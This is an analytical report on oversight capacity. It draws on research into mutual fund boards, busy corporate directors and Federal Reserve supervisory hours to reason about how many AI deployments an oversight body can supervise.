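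Of these boards, 57% held four scheduled meetings in the year. If each meeting lasted two seven-hour days, which is a guess, a director with 61 funds would have had 55 minutes of scheduled board time per fund. Directors also attended an average of about ten committee meetings a year and had a lot to read. John Bogle, the founder of the fund manager Vanguard, said that directors were paid either too little for what they should be doing or far too much for what they did.

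Unitary boards can review many funds together because the funds usually share a manager, lawyers, accountants and procedures. When a board examines the fund family's method for pricing bonds, it does so for every bond fund at once. Similarly, three hospital deployments built on one base model can share the work of testing that model.

If unitary boards save work or bargain better, investors should pay lower fees, and early studies found that they did. Among the 50 largest fund families of 1992, Tufano and Sevick found lower fees where directors sat on a larger share of the family's boards. Kong and Tang found in 2008 that families with unitary boards had lower expenses. In 2016, Lai studied whether sharing a board also helps useful knowledge spread from one fund to the next.

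Hornstein and Sisli Ciamarra (2016), in *Board Overlaps in Mutual Fund Families*, reached a less favourable conclusion about fees. For each of 3,948 stock funds in 328 families, they calculated the average share of the family's funds that the fund's directors oversaw. Funds with more overlap did not have lower total fees than other funds in the same family, although the savings reappeared in comparisons across families. Families with unitary boards may therefore be cheaper for some other reason, such as a thriftier manager, which would make the earlier results a selection effect.

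However, their method compares funds within the same family, and in a family with a unitary board, every fund has the same complete overlap. The comparison therefore depends entirely on families with more than one board. It gives good reason to doubt that a little more overlap lowers fees, but it can't show whether a fully unitary board does.

Other results in the same paper were mixed. Funds with more overlap had better returns before fees and seemed to have more skilled managers, but investors were no better off after fees. These funds also had slightly higher marketing fees. More worryingly, fund families with more overlap shifted more performance from low-fee funds to high-fee funds. A family might do this by giving its best trades to the funds that earn it the most. Funds with more overlap also did more window dressing, which means rearranging investments before a reporting date to appear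 to have held the winners.

Hornstein and Sisli Ciamarra attribute this to the directors' divided loyalties. The directors owe a duty to the investors in each fund, but the manager appoints them and provides nearly all of their information. Investors in the low-fee fund are scattered and unlikely to notice a small loss, while the manager watches closely. More time might help the board spot the transfers, but it would not give the directors a reason to object.

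In *Do independent directors and chairmen matter?*, Ferris and Yan (2007) compared the boards of 448 fund families at the end of 2002, just before regulators began to uncover two practices that cost ordinary investors money. In late trading, favoured clients bought shares after the day's price had been fixed. In market timing, clients traded rapidly on out-of-date prices. Independent directors oversaw an average of 62 funds in the 28 families that regulators later charged, compared with fewer than 19 across the whole sample.

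Much of that gap reflects size, because large families have more funds and offer more for dishonest traders to exploit. But the link remained after adjusting for a family's total assets. Doubling the number of funds per director was associated with an estimated increase of about two-thirds in the odds of scandal. The estimate was similar but less certain in a smaller sample of 124 matched families.

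This is the best evidence in the fund literature that a wide span goes with worse oversight, but it has a serious weakness. Nearly nine in ten of the families had one board, and in those families the number of funds per director is the number of funds in the family. Ferris and Yan therefore couldn't separate the effect of an overworked board from that of a complicated business. Having several boards didn't obviously protect families either. At least ten of the 28 charged families had several boards, compared with 50 of all 448, though again large families were the most likely to have them.

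A more specific safeguard, the pricing committee, did stand out. Some boards had one to oversee how the funds priced their shares, which was the weakness that market timers exploited. In the full sample, the odds of scandal were more than 80% lower for families with such a committee. Neither the share of independent directors nor an independent chair made a clear difference. Only 28 families were charged, so any of these estimates could be well off, but it makes sense that a few people who watch one risky process across all the funds might catch what a full board misses.

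*Board of Director Configurations in Mutual Fund Sponsors* (Fraser, 2003), a doctoral thesis on 23 of the largest fund families, offers some support for cluster boards. Fifteen families had a single board, which covered about 60 funds on average. The other eight had 41 boards between them, each covering about 14 funds. In the families with several boards, 55% of the funds under a typical board beat the average return of funds of the same type elsewhere, compared with 32% in the single-board families. Expenses did not differ significantly between the two groups.

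The sample is small, and eight families supplied almost three-quarters of the boards. And when Fraser counted funds instead of boards, the share of funds with both good returns and low expenses was about the same under either arrangement. Even if the advantage is real, a narrow span might not be the cause. Directors in families with several boards oversaw fewer funds, but they could also specialise, because these families tended to group similar funds under each board.

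### Do AI deployments share these conditions?

The fund evidence doesn't support a limit of 20 seats or 60 funds. Large portfolios were common, and no researcher found a number at which supervision collapsed. Directors could handle these portfolios largely because someone else had already reduced each fund to a short set of comparable figures. An administrator calculates the fund's value, an auditor tests its accounts, and a director can scan a page of returns and spot a fund whose results are suspiciously good.

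Few AI deployments come with anything similar. A hospital that wants to know how often its discharge-letter assistant leaves out a drug has to define an omission, choose a sample of letters and pay a clinician to read them. It then needs a quite different process for the assistant that answers patients' messages. Copies of the CT tool would be more like funds, since the committee could compare their rates of missed bleeds.

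The figures also need to come from someone other than the person being judged. A hospital committee often gets its figures from the vendor and the department that asked for the tool. Funds have outside administrators and auditors, which helps, but Weavering's administrator kept calculating values from worthless swaps. An AI oversight body would likewise need staff to check some of its scores at the source. The DMS model could transfer fairly easily, because an oversight firm could share testers, clinicians and lawyers among many clients. But it would need to be staffed like DMS, and most current AI committees are not.

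An outside body with many AI companies as clients could be as independent as a busy fund director, since it could drop any one of them. But its departure would need to harm the company. Hedge fund investors can withdraw their money if a director resigns, but a patient usually doesn't know which model analyzed their scan, let alone that a reviewer has resigned over it. Hospitals and other business customers could put pressure on the company instead by refusing to buy from it after its reviewers left.

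By contrast, an AI company's internal board gets the savings of a unitary board but also has the conflict that Hornstein and Sisli Ciamarra describe. If one product earns most of the revenue, the company may prefer that its board spend its limited hours on getting that product approved. The users of a small, neglected deployment would then be in much the same position as investors in the low-fee fund.

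The comparison between fund directors and AI oversight bodies is weakest on timing. A director with a hundred funds can spread the quarterly meetings over the calendar, but deployments that share a base model all need attention at once when that model changes. Many hedge funds also needed attention at the same time in 2008, but nobody recorded how the directors with the most seats divided their time.

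## What happens when a company director's workload suddenly changes?

Researchers have studied surges of work more closely on the boards of ordinary companies. They looked for events that suddenly gave a director more or less work at one company, such as a colleague's death or a merger, and checked what happened at the director's other companies.

*Going Overboard?* (Cashman, Gillan and Jun, 2012) cites an estimate by the National Association of Corporate Directors that one company directorship took an average of 228 hours in 2011. At that rate, three seats would take almost 700 hours a year, and many directors also run a company of their own. By comparison, a full-time Cayman director with 100 seats has 18 hours a year for each fund.

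### Why comparing busy and less busy directors misleads

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied 508 large American industrial companies between 1989 and 1995. They used the usual definition of a busy director as one with three or more board seats, and counted a board as busy if at least half of its outside directors were busy. They call the three-seat threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but it split their directors roughly in half and matched earlier research and advice from an investors' group that directors should sit on no more than two boards.

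Companies with busy boards were slightly less profitable, with a return on assets 0.24 percentage points lower than other companies. Their market-to-book ratio, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets in the accounts, was about 0.04 lower. An earlier study found a drop of the same size when a board grew from eight directors to nine.

The difference in how boards treated failing chief executives was more striking. When a company's return on assets fell 50% relative to its industry, a board that wasn't busy became about 3.5 percentage points more likely to force out the chief executive, while a busy board became only 0.6 points more likely to do so. The sample contained just 58 forced departures, so these estimates are rough.

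The link between seats and company value disappeared when Fich and Shivdasani used the average number of seats per outside director. An average can be high even when most directors hold few seats. At the newspaper company Gannett, for example, the five outside directors held 17 seats between them, but one man held nine and three of the others had only one or two each. A board may cope better with one overloaded member than with a moderately overloaded majority.

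These correlations don't show that extra seats make directors worse, because companies offer more seats to able directors. Suppose a talented director with five seats supervises each company as well as an average director with two. A researcher comparing them would conclude that workload makes no difference, although the talented director would do even better with two seats. In Fich and Shivdasani's data, directors whose other companies performed well tended to hold more seats, which is evidence of this selection effect. Selection can also make busy directors look worse than they are, if companies that are already badly run prefer directors with no time to look closely.

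Using data from 1999 to 2008, Cashman and colleagues found that busy directors were associated with better company performance across a broad sample that included smaller companies. When they compared each company with itself in other years, which removes any lasting differences between companies, the relationship turned negative.

Even that comparison has a weakness. Hauser points out in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* that the number of outside seats held by a board's directors changes mostly because people join or leave the board, and a new director brings different abilities as well as a different workload. A better test would follow the same director as their workload changes for reasons unrelated to the company under study.

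### Deaths, mergers and turmoil in other industries

A colleague's death can provide such a test. Suppose a director of company A dies, and the other members of the director's committee have to take over some of the work. One of them also sits on the board of company B. That member now has less time for company B, even though nothing has happened there.

Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, in *Distracted Directors*, found 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which gave them 2,551 companies in the position of company B. In 843 cases, the shared director had served on a committee with the person who died. The other cases formed a comparison group, in which the shared director had lost a colleague but gained no committee work. After sudden deaths, share prices fell 1.55% in the first group and showed no clear change in the comparison group. The difference between the groups,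 a loss of 1.74%, is the estimated effect of the extra work. The loss was greater if the director or the board was already busy.

A fall in the share price shows only that investors expected worse supervision. But Falato and colleagues also found that the affected companies' reported earnings became less reliable and their chief executives extracted more pay, so investors seem to have been right.

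Hauser studied the opposite change, a drop in workload. When one company buys another, most of the acquired company's directors lose their seats and have more time for their other boards. Among companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms, the loss of one outside seat was associated with an increase of about 0.3% in return on assets. For the median company, that meant nearly $6 million more in operating income. The directors were also about 4% more likely to join committees on their remaining boards, which suggests they spent some of the freed time there.

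Hauser gives two reasons to doubt that the merger itself improved these directors, by teaching them something or frightening them into working harder. First, the gains were largest when the lost board was far away, as one would expect if the director had saved travelling time. Second, takeover bids that later collapsed produced no similar improvement. Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the study with a longer sample and confirmed the result.

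A director who loses a seat also loses contacts, however, and a death leaves investors guessing about the replacement. Wang Renjie and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director attention and firm value*, avoided both problems by studying directors whose seats stayed the same. If a director sits on the boards of a software company and a carmaker, for example, the carmaker probably needs more of the director's time in a quarter when car shares swing wildly. The researchers sorted companies into 49 industries and each quarter identified up to ten industries with the largest unusual swings. They then followed 2,264 companies from 1996 to 2017 to see what happened when one of these swings hit another industry where their outside directors had seats.

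Distracted directors were about 10% more likely to attend fewer than three-quarters of a company's meetings in a year, and about 20% more likely if shares in the other industry had fallen. Only about 2% of directors normally attended so few meetings, so a 10% increase amounts to about two extra cases per thousand. Directors were also less likely to miss meetings at companies in the industry in turmoil, so they seem to have shifted their attention to those companies.

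The estimated cost to the neglected companies was much larger. At the average level of distraction, Tobin's Q, a measure much like the market-to-book ratio, was up to 3.3% lower than with no distraction, and shares lagged by about 0.7 percentage points a quarter. Value also fell when the other industry was booming, so bad news spreading between industries can't fully explain the drop.

It is hard to see how such a small change in attendance could lower a company's value by 3%. The attendance records are too crude to show when a director goes from attending every meeting to attending four in five, or attends without having read the papers. Still, the estimate for company value may include effects other than lost attention.

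Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, studied a wider set of distractions, including illness, major awards and trouble at another company, and found a larger change in attendance. Distracted directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of meetings. About a fifth of independent directors had a serious distraction in a typical year, so a board of ten would probably have one or two distracted members at any time.

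These researchers measured what happens when directors with a few board seats gain or lose some work. Their results are good evidence that workload matters, but they can't show how many seats are too many.

### When work at one company helps another

Extra work at one company doesn't always harm the other companies a director serves. A director who sits on the boards of a supplier and its customer may learn something useful about the customer while investigating the supplier's accounts. In the model in *Busy Directors* (Ljungqvist and Raff, 2017), the effect on the second company depends on whether such knowledge carries over and on how the director's colleagues there respond.

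Colleagues may match the director's effort, because they don't want to look lazy or because a fraud investigation works better when several people take part. Or they may offset it, doing less when the director does more and covering when the director does less. When the director suddenly has more work at the first company, the combinations have these effects on supervision at the second:

| | Colleagues match the director's effort | Colleagues offset the director's effort |
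|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge carries over** | The director does more and so do colleagues, so supervision improves | The director does more but colleagues do less, so it may improve or worsen |
| **Knowledge doesn't carry over** | The director does less and so do colleagues, so supervision worsens | The director does less but colleagues do more, so it may worsen or improve |

Ljungqvist and Raff tested the model using the closure of 43 brokers' research departments between 2000 and 2008. More than 4,000 times, a company lost an analyst who had been examining it for investors, and its directors responded by watching it more closely. On average, those directors did less monitoring at their other companies. But directors increased their monitoring at both companies when the two were in related industries or when one's results helped to predict the other's.

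Daniliuc and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since companies gained more when their director lost a seat in a different industry than when the director lost one in the same industry. A seat in the same industry also takes up time, but it probably teaches the director more that is useful on other boards.

When one director was distracted and did less, the rest of the board usually did less too. They made up for the missing work only when their own company was in a crisis. The chair of an oversight body therefore shouldn't assume that other members will cover for a distracted colleague outside a crisis.

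### Young companies and useful connections

Busy directors may also bring valuable experience. *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2011) studied venture-backed companies that were going public. About 49% had busy boards, and the study found no sign that these boards harmed them. One executive said that 20 minutes with their board member, who held 19 other seats, were worth hours with a less experienced mentor.

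In the 2013 version of the paper, Field and colleagues suggest that busy directors may be weaker monitors but excellent advisers. Young companies need a lot of advice, and the benefits of busy directors were smallest among the Forbes 500, the very large companies that Fich and Shivdasani had studied. This could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. However, part of the benefit may be due to selection, since good investors also pick good startups.

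Venture capitalists also seem to perform worse when their workload rises. *Busy Venture Capitalists and Investment Performance* (Abuzov, 2019) found that startups funded while their investor was busy taking another company public were 9% less likely to go public or find a buyer. The investors may have chosen those startups less carefully, helped them less afterwards, or both.

Brown, Dai and Zur also used seats lost through mergers to try to separate the value of a director's time from the value of their connections. They report in *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the director's remaining companies usually performed better, but that performance stayed the same or got worse if the lost seat was on a very well-connected board. Connections clearly affected how well boards advised on strategy, but had no significant effect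 on how well they monitored financial reporting, which depended mainly on how busy the directors were.

An AI oversight body's main job is to monitor, so its members' connections are a weaker reason to give them a heavy workload. Experience with similar systems is more useful, because a member who has seen the same fault elsewhere will know where to look for it.

### Why company value is a poor measure of oversight

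Brown, Dai and Zur's results also show why it is risky to judge supervision by profits or share prices, which both monitoring and advice can affect. A well-connected director could raise a company's value by finding it a good partner while failing to read its accounts. Market-to-book ratios also reflect investors' hopes for future growth, as Fich and Shivdasani acknowledge.

Neglect can also lower a company's value for reasons that have little to do with safety. Wang Renjie and Verwijmeren found that companies with distracted directors invested less and announced fewer takeovers, and did not catch up once the directors' attention returned. They concluded that managers were making less effort. Shareholders lose money when managers are idle, but a hospital with a neglected AI committee has more reason to fear that departments will launch tools the committee should have stopped.

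Shareholders and the people at risk may also want different things. A board that does its job well by blocking a profitable but dangerous product may lower the company's value. The results on accounting quality and the dismissal of failing chief executives are therefore more relevant to AI oversight than the larger share-price figures. Masulis and Zhang found that accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, which checks the accounts, and this is a fairly direct sign of worse supervision.

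### A serious incident at one AI deployment

If AI overseers behave like company directors, a serious incident at one deployment will leave them with less attention for the others. In the earlier example, an incident took an hour from each of the board's ten members, which was half of the board's twenty hours that week. Two incidents in the same week would leave no time for the other 23 deployments. The board would probably postpone work that nobody was asking for, such as reading the monitoring reports on tools that had drawn no complaints.

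The loss should be smaller when knowledge of one deployment also applies to others. If the hospital's discharge-letter assistant starts leaving out drugs because of a fault in its base model, then by investigating the fault, the committee will also learn something about the assistant that answers patients' messages, which uses the same model. The committee would learn very little about either assistant from investigating why the CT tool missed a bleed.

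## What does bank supervision show about staff hours and failures?

Bank supervision provides the best available evidence on how an overseer's effort affects the outcome. Examiners at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, report each week how many hours they spent on each bank, and researchers can compare those hours with what later happened to the bank. Company directors rarely record how many hours they spend on each board, so researchers had to infer their attention from deaths, mergers and missed meetings.

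### What examiners do

*The Economics of Bank Supervision*, a 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, explains how supervision differs from regulation. Regulators write rules about things they can measure, such as how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors also use information that is harder to measure, such as whether a bank's risk managers are sidelined when executives make important decisions. They monitor the bank and intervene if they are worried, for example by restricting its growth or making it sell assets. A bank that expects a visit may also take fewer risks.

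According to Liberty Street Economics, it is nearly impossible to tell from a single bank failure whether the supervisors did their job, because supervisors can think a bank safer or riskier than it is, and a careful bank can fail through bad luck. Researchers need records on hundreds of banks to make that judgment.

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) uses records of Federal Reserve staff hours from 1998 to 2014 for about 770 bank holding companies (companies that own banks), each with at least $1 billion in assets. Fed staff spent an average of about 1,500 hours a year on each company, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time job. Companies with more than $10 billion in assets got almost 6,900 hours, while smaller ones got about 310, or eight weeks of one person's time. Other agencies also examine the banks that these companies own, so the total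 hours were higher.

The Fed rates each company from 1 (safest) to 5. The study's main outcome was "severe stress", meaning that the company failed or had a rating of 4 or 5 during the following year, which happened in 5.3% of cases. The study also measured failures alone, which matter most but are rare, and very low profits. These are a useful check on the main outcome because supervisors assign the ratings themselves, and a closer look could lead to a worse rating even if the bank was no riskier.

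### How the study separated cause from selection

Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them. A bank rated 3 got nearly four times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1. A simple comparison of hours and outcomes could therefore make supervision look useless or even harmful. When Eisenbach and colleagues made such a comparison, controlling for size and rating, extra hours appeared to have no effect on severe stress.

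Their model starts with a supervisor who has a fixed stock of hours to divide among a group of banks. Each bank's chance of distress in the next year depends on its own riskiness and on the intensity of supervision:

chance of distress = Φ(riskiness − γ × intensity)

intensity = ln(hours) − α × ln(assets)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. γ measures how much supervision helps, and α measures how quickly the hours needed rise with a bank's size. Because the model uses the logarithm of hours, going from 100 to 200 hours adds as much intensity as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The researchers assumed these diminishing returns and did not test them against other patterns.

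The supervisor divides its hours among banks to minimize their total chance of distress, giving more weight to banks whose failure would matter more. When the hours are divided best, moving one from one bank to another would gain nothing. If a bank gets into trouble, an hour there becomes more valuable, and the supervisor has to take it from another bank. Economists call the value of one more hour its shadow cost, which is high where a few examiners cover many large or troubled banks.

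To estimate γ, the researchers needed changes in supervisory hours that were unrelated to a bank's own risk. They found three sources of such changes, known as instruments.

One source of variation in a bank's supervision hours was trouble at other banks in its district. Each of the Fed's twelve districts has its own examiners, who supply 95% of the hours at banks there. When other banks in the district need more attention, the bank gets less. A regional slump could increase the other banks' needs and also harm the bank itself, so the researchers controlled for the bank's current rating.

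A bank's rank within its district also affects how much supervision it gets. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that the largest banks in each district get more attention than equally large banks elsewhere. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated the extra attention at 86%. A bank with $30 billion in assets might rank among the five largest in one district but not in another, without being any riskier. When Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts, the top-ranked banks, which received more supervision, were less risky.

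The last was the examination calendar, under which simple, well-rated banks with less than $10 billion in assets need an examination only every two years, while others need one every year. For these smaller banks, an extra examination in one year was followed by about half as many hours in the next. Rezende and Wu had used a similar rule to study commercial banks and found that more frequent examinations went with fewer loan losses and late payments, according to the summary in Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*.

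The three methods gave these estimates of what doubling a bank's hours does to its chance of severe stress:

| Why the hours changed | Banks that supply most of the evidence | Change in the chance of severe stress |
|---|---|---|
| Other banks in the district needed attention | All sizes | −1.9 percentage points |
| The bank ranked among the largest in its district | Large | −5.9 points |
| The examination calendar | Small | −3.0 points |
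| All three combined | All sizes | −2.3 points |

The estimates differ by less than chance could explain. Their agreement is reassuring because each method has different weaknesses and relies on different banks.

### How much did extra hours help?

The combined estimate of 2.3 points is large compared with the average risk of 5.3%. Almost all the benefit came from risky banks. Extra hours made practically no difference at banks rated 1, but doubling them lowered the chance of severe stress by about 8 points at banks rated 3 or worse, where the average risk was 26%.

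The researchers estimated a slope for small changes in hours and then scaled it up. Their "100% increase" is one unit on the logarithmic scale, which means multiplying hours by about 2.7. On the same slope, doubling hours would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points on average and by about 5.5 points at risky banks. For outright failure, the published figure is a fall of about one point from a base of 0.5%, which is impossible because the risk can't fall below zero. The slope is a better guide to the effect of a 10% increase in hours than of a doubling.

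Supervision seems to have worked mainly by preventing very bad results. With more hours of supervision, banks became less likely to have unusually large provisions for bad loans or unusually low gains on their investments, but their average results changed little. They also became more likely to have very high running costs, which the researchers think reflects the cost of complying with supervisors' demands. Measuring only average performance could therefore miss most of what supervision achieves.

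### One large bank or ten small ones

Eisenbach and colleagues also estimated α, which measures how quickly the supervisory hours a bank needs grow with its size. Their central estimate is about 0.6, so a bank 10% larger needs about 6% more hours for the same chance of distress. A bank ten times as large would need about four times the hours, since 10^0.6 is roughly 4.

This saving comes from the size of a bank, and it doesn't apply to the number of banks. Ten separate banks, each as large as the original, would need about ten times the hours:

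| Banks to supervise | Total assets | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| One bank | 1 | 1 |
| One bank ten times as large | 10 | About 4 |
| Ten banks of the original size | 10 | 10 |

The 0.6 therefore doesn't support the claim that an oversight body with ten times as many AI deployments needs only four times the staff. The study also doesn't show that ten banks take exactly ten times as many hours as one, because its model simply adds up the hours at each bank and has no term for work that serves several at once. The model can't measure, for example, the time an examiner presumably saves at one bank after studying the local property market for another.

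The figure of 0.6 is also uncertain. The researchers' estimate was 0.52 when they measured severe stress, 0.60 for failure and 0.76 for low profits, and they couldn't rule out a true value of 1 for the last, which would mean no saving. Across this range of estimates, the bank ten times as large would need between 3.3 and 5.8 times the hours. Part of the saving may arise because large banks spread their risks more widely and so need less supervision, rather than because they are easier to examine. Either way, the result is the same for a supervisor planning a budget. The researchers point out that breaking up large banks would increase risk unless supervisors got many more staff.

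In practice, the Fed spent nearly twice as many hours on a bank twice as large. The researchers infer that the Fed supervised large banks more intensively because its supervisors cared much more about failures at those banks, which can damage the whole financial system.

Supervisors also seem to have spent too little time on risky banks, if the aim was to prevent as many cases of distress as possible. They spent several times as many hours on those banks as on safe ones, but the model implies that the gap should have been larger. The researchers estimate that this reluctance to shift more hours weakened the response to risk by about 30%. Supervisors may have given too much weight to very unlikely failures at safe banks, or overestimated the health of troubled ones. This conclusion depends on whether the model is right about how much an extra hour achieves at each kind of bank.

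### Where the hours went in the financial crisis

A crisis creates more work at many banks at once, and supervisors have to find the hours for it. Liberty Street Economics reports that when some banks in a district were in distress, supervisors took time from small banks and left the large banks' hours unchanged. Many of those small banks normally got only about 310 hours a year, so there was little to cut.

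The 2007–09 financial crisis created a much larger surge. More banks became risky, and the Fed began supervising additional companies, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. By 2010 almost a third of the banks it supervised were rated 3 or worse. The Fed increased its supervisory staff by roughly half, but only gradually. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shadow cost of an hour rose by more than 50% between 2006 and 2009, stayed high through 2011 and returned to about its old level only in 2014.

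In the model, bank distress would have been about 10% lower over the following years if the Fed had already had its 2014 staffing in 2007. The benefit would have been greatest in 2007 and 2008, when the chance of severe stress would have fallen by about 2.5 percentage points a year. This estimate can't account for everything else a larger staff might have changed, but it suggests that a supervisor needs spare capacity before a crisis, because hiring takes years.

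The Fed also moved hours towards large banks after 2008. After adjusting for size and rating, hours at banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose by about 90%, while hours at smaller banks fell by more than 20%. According to the model, without this shift:

- the chance of severe stress would have been about 0.1 percentage points higher at large banks;
- it would have been about 1.1 points lower at small banks;
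- the average across all banks would have been about 0.9 points lower.

The shift therefore increased the average bank's risk, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake. The effect almost disappears when banks are weighted by assets, and the collapse of one very large bank can do more harm than many small failures. Supervisors accepted more trouble at small banks in exchange for slightly less at the banks they feared most. They made a similar trade-off by giving extra attention to each district's largest banks. Without that attention, the average chance of severe stress would have been about 0.6 points lower, and the asset-weighted average would have barely changed.

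Eisenbach and colleagues roughly estimate whether more supervision would pay for itself. A 1% increase in the Fed's supervision budget would have cost $16 million in 2017 and, by their figures, saved about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. Adding 1% to the budgets of two other agencies that the Fed relies on brings the cost to $47 million. But they apply the average fall in failure risk to all bank assets, and most of those assets belong to large banks, which fail much less often. The true saving is probably considerably smaller, though it could still exceed the cost.

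### The supervisors who stayed in Little Rock

The Fed study estimates the effect of fairly ordinary changes in hours, while Kandrac and Schlusche studied what happened when supervision almost vanished. They looked at American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent money for homes. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the thrifts. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport links.

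Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than move, and only two of those who moved were field supervisors. These two split responsibility for the region's nearly 500 thrifts, about 250 each. Later in the decade, when many thrifts were in trouble, a supervisor normally had at most three.

The thrifts also had examiners, who worked for a separate office and mostly stayed, but they only checked whether the accounts followed the rules. Supervisors judged whether loans were sound and pressed thrifts' boards to correct problems, so the region lost most of the people with the authority to act on what the examiners found. The number of examinations also fell and did not recover until 1986. A government drive to cut staff made it harder to hire replacements, and in 1984 the share of trainees among the region's examiners was about twice the national share.

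The move is useful to researchers because it had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition, and federally chartered thrifts in other regions were subject to the same rules. Kandrac and Schlusche compared how much the two groups held, before and after the move, in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and investments in subsidiaries, which were all riskier than home mortgages. Before the move, these made up about 7.5% of assets in the Dallas region, and the share was following the same trend as in other regions. Afterwards it rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere. Thrifts had very little capital at the time, so even modest losses on the extra loans could have made many of them insolvent.

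The researchers tested in several ways whether Texas's oil boom and property bubble, rather than supervision, explained the increase in risk. Thrifts in Arkansas, which was in the Dallas region but produced little oil, took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another region. Thrifts in Texas behaved no differently from those in the rest of the Dallas region. Most convincingly, similar commercial banks in the same places, which had different supervisors, showed no increase in risk.

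The timing of the recovery also suggests that supervision helped cause it. At the start of 1986, ten other regions agreed to lend a total of 250 staff for an intensive six-week round of examinations. Many thrifts had not had a full examination for two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

By then, much of the damage was done. When thrifts in the Dallas region failed, the government insurance fund lost about 30 cents more per dollar of assets than it did elsewhere, after controlling for local conditions and the thrifts' finances. Failed thrifts there were also about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed, which suggests that supervisors had been slow to shut them. The evidence on the cost of failures is weaker than that on lending, because too few thrifts failed before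 1983 for a comparison over time. The 2021 version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, adds that thrifts with less supervision grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

The Dallas case is strong evidence that supervision matters, but it gives little information about how many institutions one supervisor can handle. The limit could be almost anywhere between three thrifts and 250. The region lost experience as well as staff hours, and a new recruit in Dallas could not immediately replace someone who had known the same thrifts for ten years.

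Losing local knowledge can itself be harmful. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* found that after a US regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more, lent more and paid out more cash than similar banks nearby. The effects were stronger where the closure lengthened the supervisor's drive to the bank, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017). More distant supervisors have more trouble learning things that aren't in the accounts, and each visit takes more of their time.

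### Silicon Valley Bank and the recent staff cuts

When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors' problem may not have been a lack of hours. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, blames poor focus. *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on Modernizing Supervision and Regulation* argues that examiners had taken on an ever-growing range of tasks and overlooked or played down severe risks from rising interest rates and sudden withdrawals. An independent review she commissioned found that examiners had been slow to act on risks they had already identified, according to 杨's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*, a Chinese news report from October 2026. Bowman also said that the Fed's many committees delayed decisions and blurred responsibility.

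If these accounts are right, more staff might have made little difference, because finding a fault doesn't help if nobody acts on it. But Bowman has been cutting supervisory staff, so she has a reason to prefer explanations other than understaffing. The explanations also overlap, since an examiner with too many tasks may well be slow to follow up on the most serious one.

In October 2025 Bowman told staff that the Fed's supervision and regulation division in Washington would shrink by 30% by the end of 2026, from 500 people to about 350, according to a memo seen by Banking Dive. The Fed plans to cut its whole workforce by only about 10%. Reuters' *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%* reported that the Fed would rely on retirements, voluntary departures and not replacing people who left. This avoids forced redundancies but gives managers less control over which skills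 they lose. PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* reported that Bowman had reorganised the division by June 2026, though the new memo reportedly did not mention job cuts. *The oversight gap* (Ryan, 2026) describes shrinking workforces at the two other main federal bank supervisors.

The Washington staff set policy, while the twelve regional Reserve Banks employ the people who examine banks, so a 30% cut in Washington doesn't mean that each bank gets 30% fewer hours. The Fed has also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedural faults. If they drop only unimportant work, they could spend as long as before on the risks that matter. However, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the cuts were coming just as regulators loosened other safeguards. Former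 regulators also warned in Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* that the division could become less efficient.

In October 2026 Bowman also announced that the Fed will group supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). This could help if the new regions share examiners, because Eisenbach and colleagues found that some districts were persistently shorter of staff hours than others. But the gain would probably be modest, since in their model even a single national pool lowered the average chance of severe stress by less than 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.2 points with banks weighted by assets.

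No one has yet measured the effects of the cuts. In July 2026 the Fed's inspector general reported that staff had taken several months to update their findings after banks had fixed the problems (Campbell, 2026, *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*). An overstretched staff would be expected to have such delays, but no evidence links them to the cuts. The Fed study compared each year's hours with bank distress in the following year, so on that timetable any effect of the 2026 cuts on banks would start to appear in 2027.

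## What do inspectorates show about the number of sites per inspector?

The Fed study counted the hours supervisors spent on each bank in a year but didn't test whether one long examination works better than several short ones. Inspectorates, the agencies that send people to check factories, kitchens and power plants, offer better evidence on this question. Researchers have studied how often inspectors visit, how long they spend on each case and how they choose where to go.

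A ratio of sites to inspectors combines these choices into a single number. For an inspector who visits every site equally often, the ratio is:

sites per inspector = (inspection hours per year ÷ hours per visit) × years between visits

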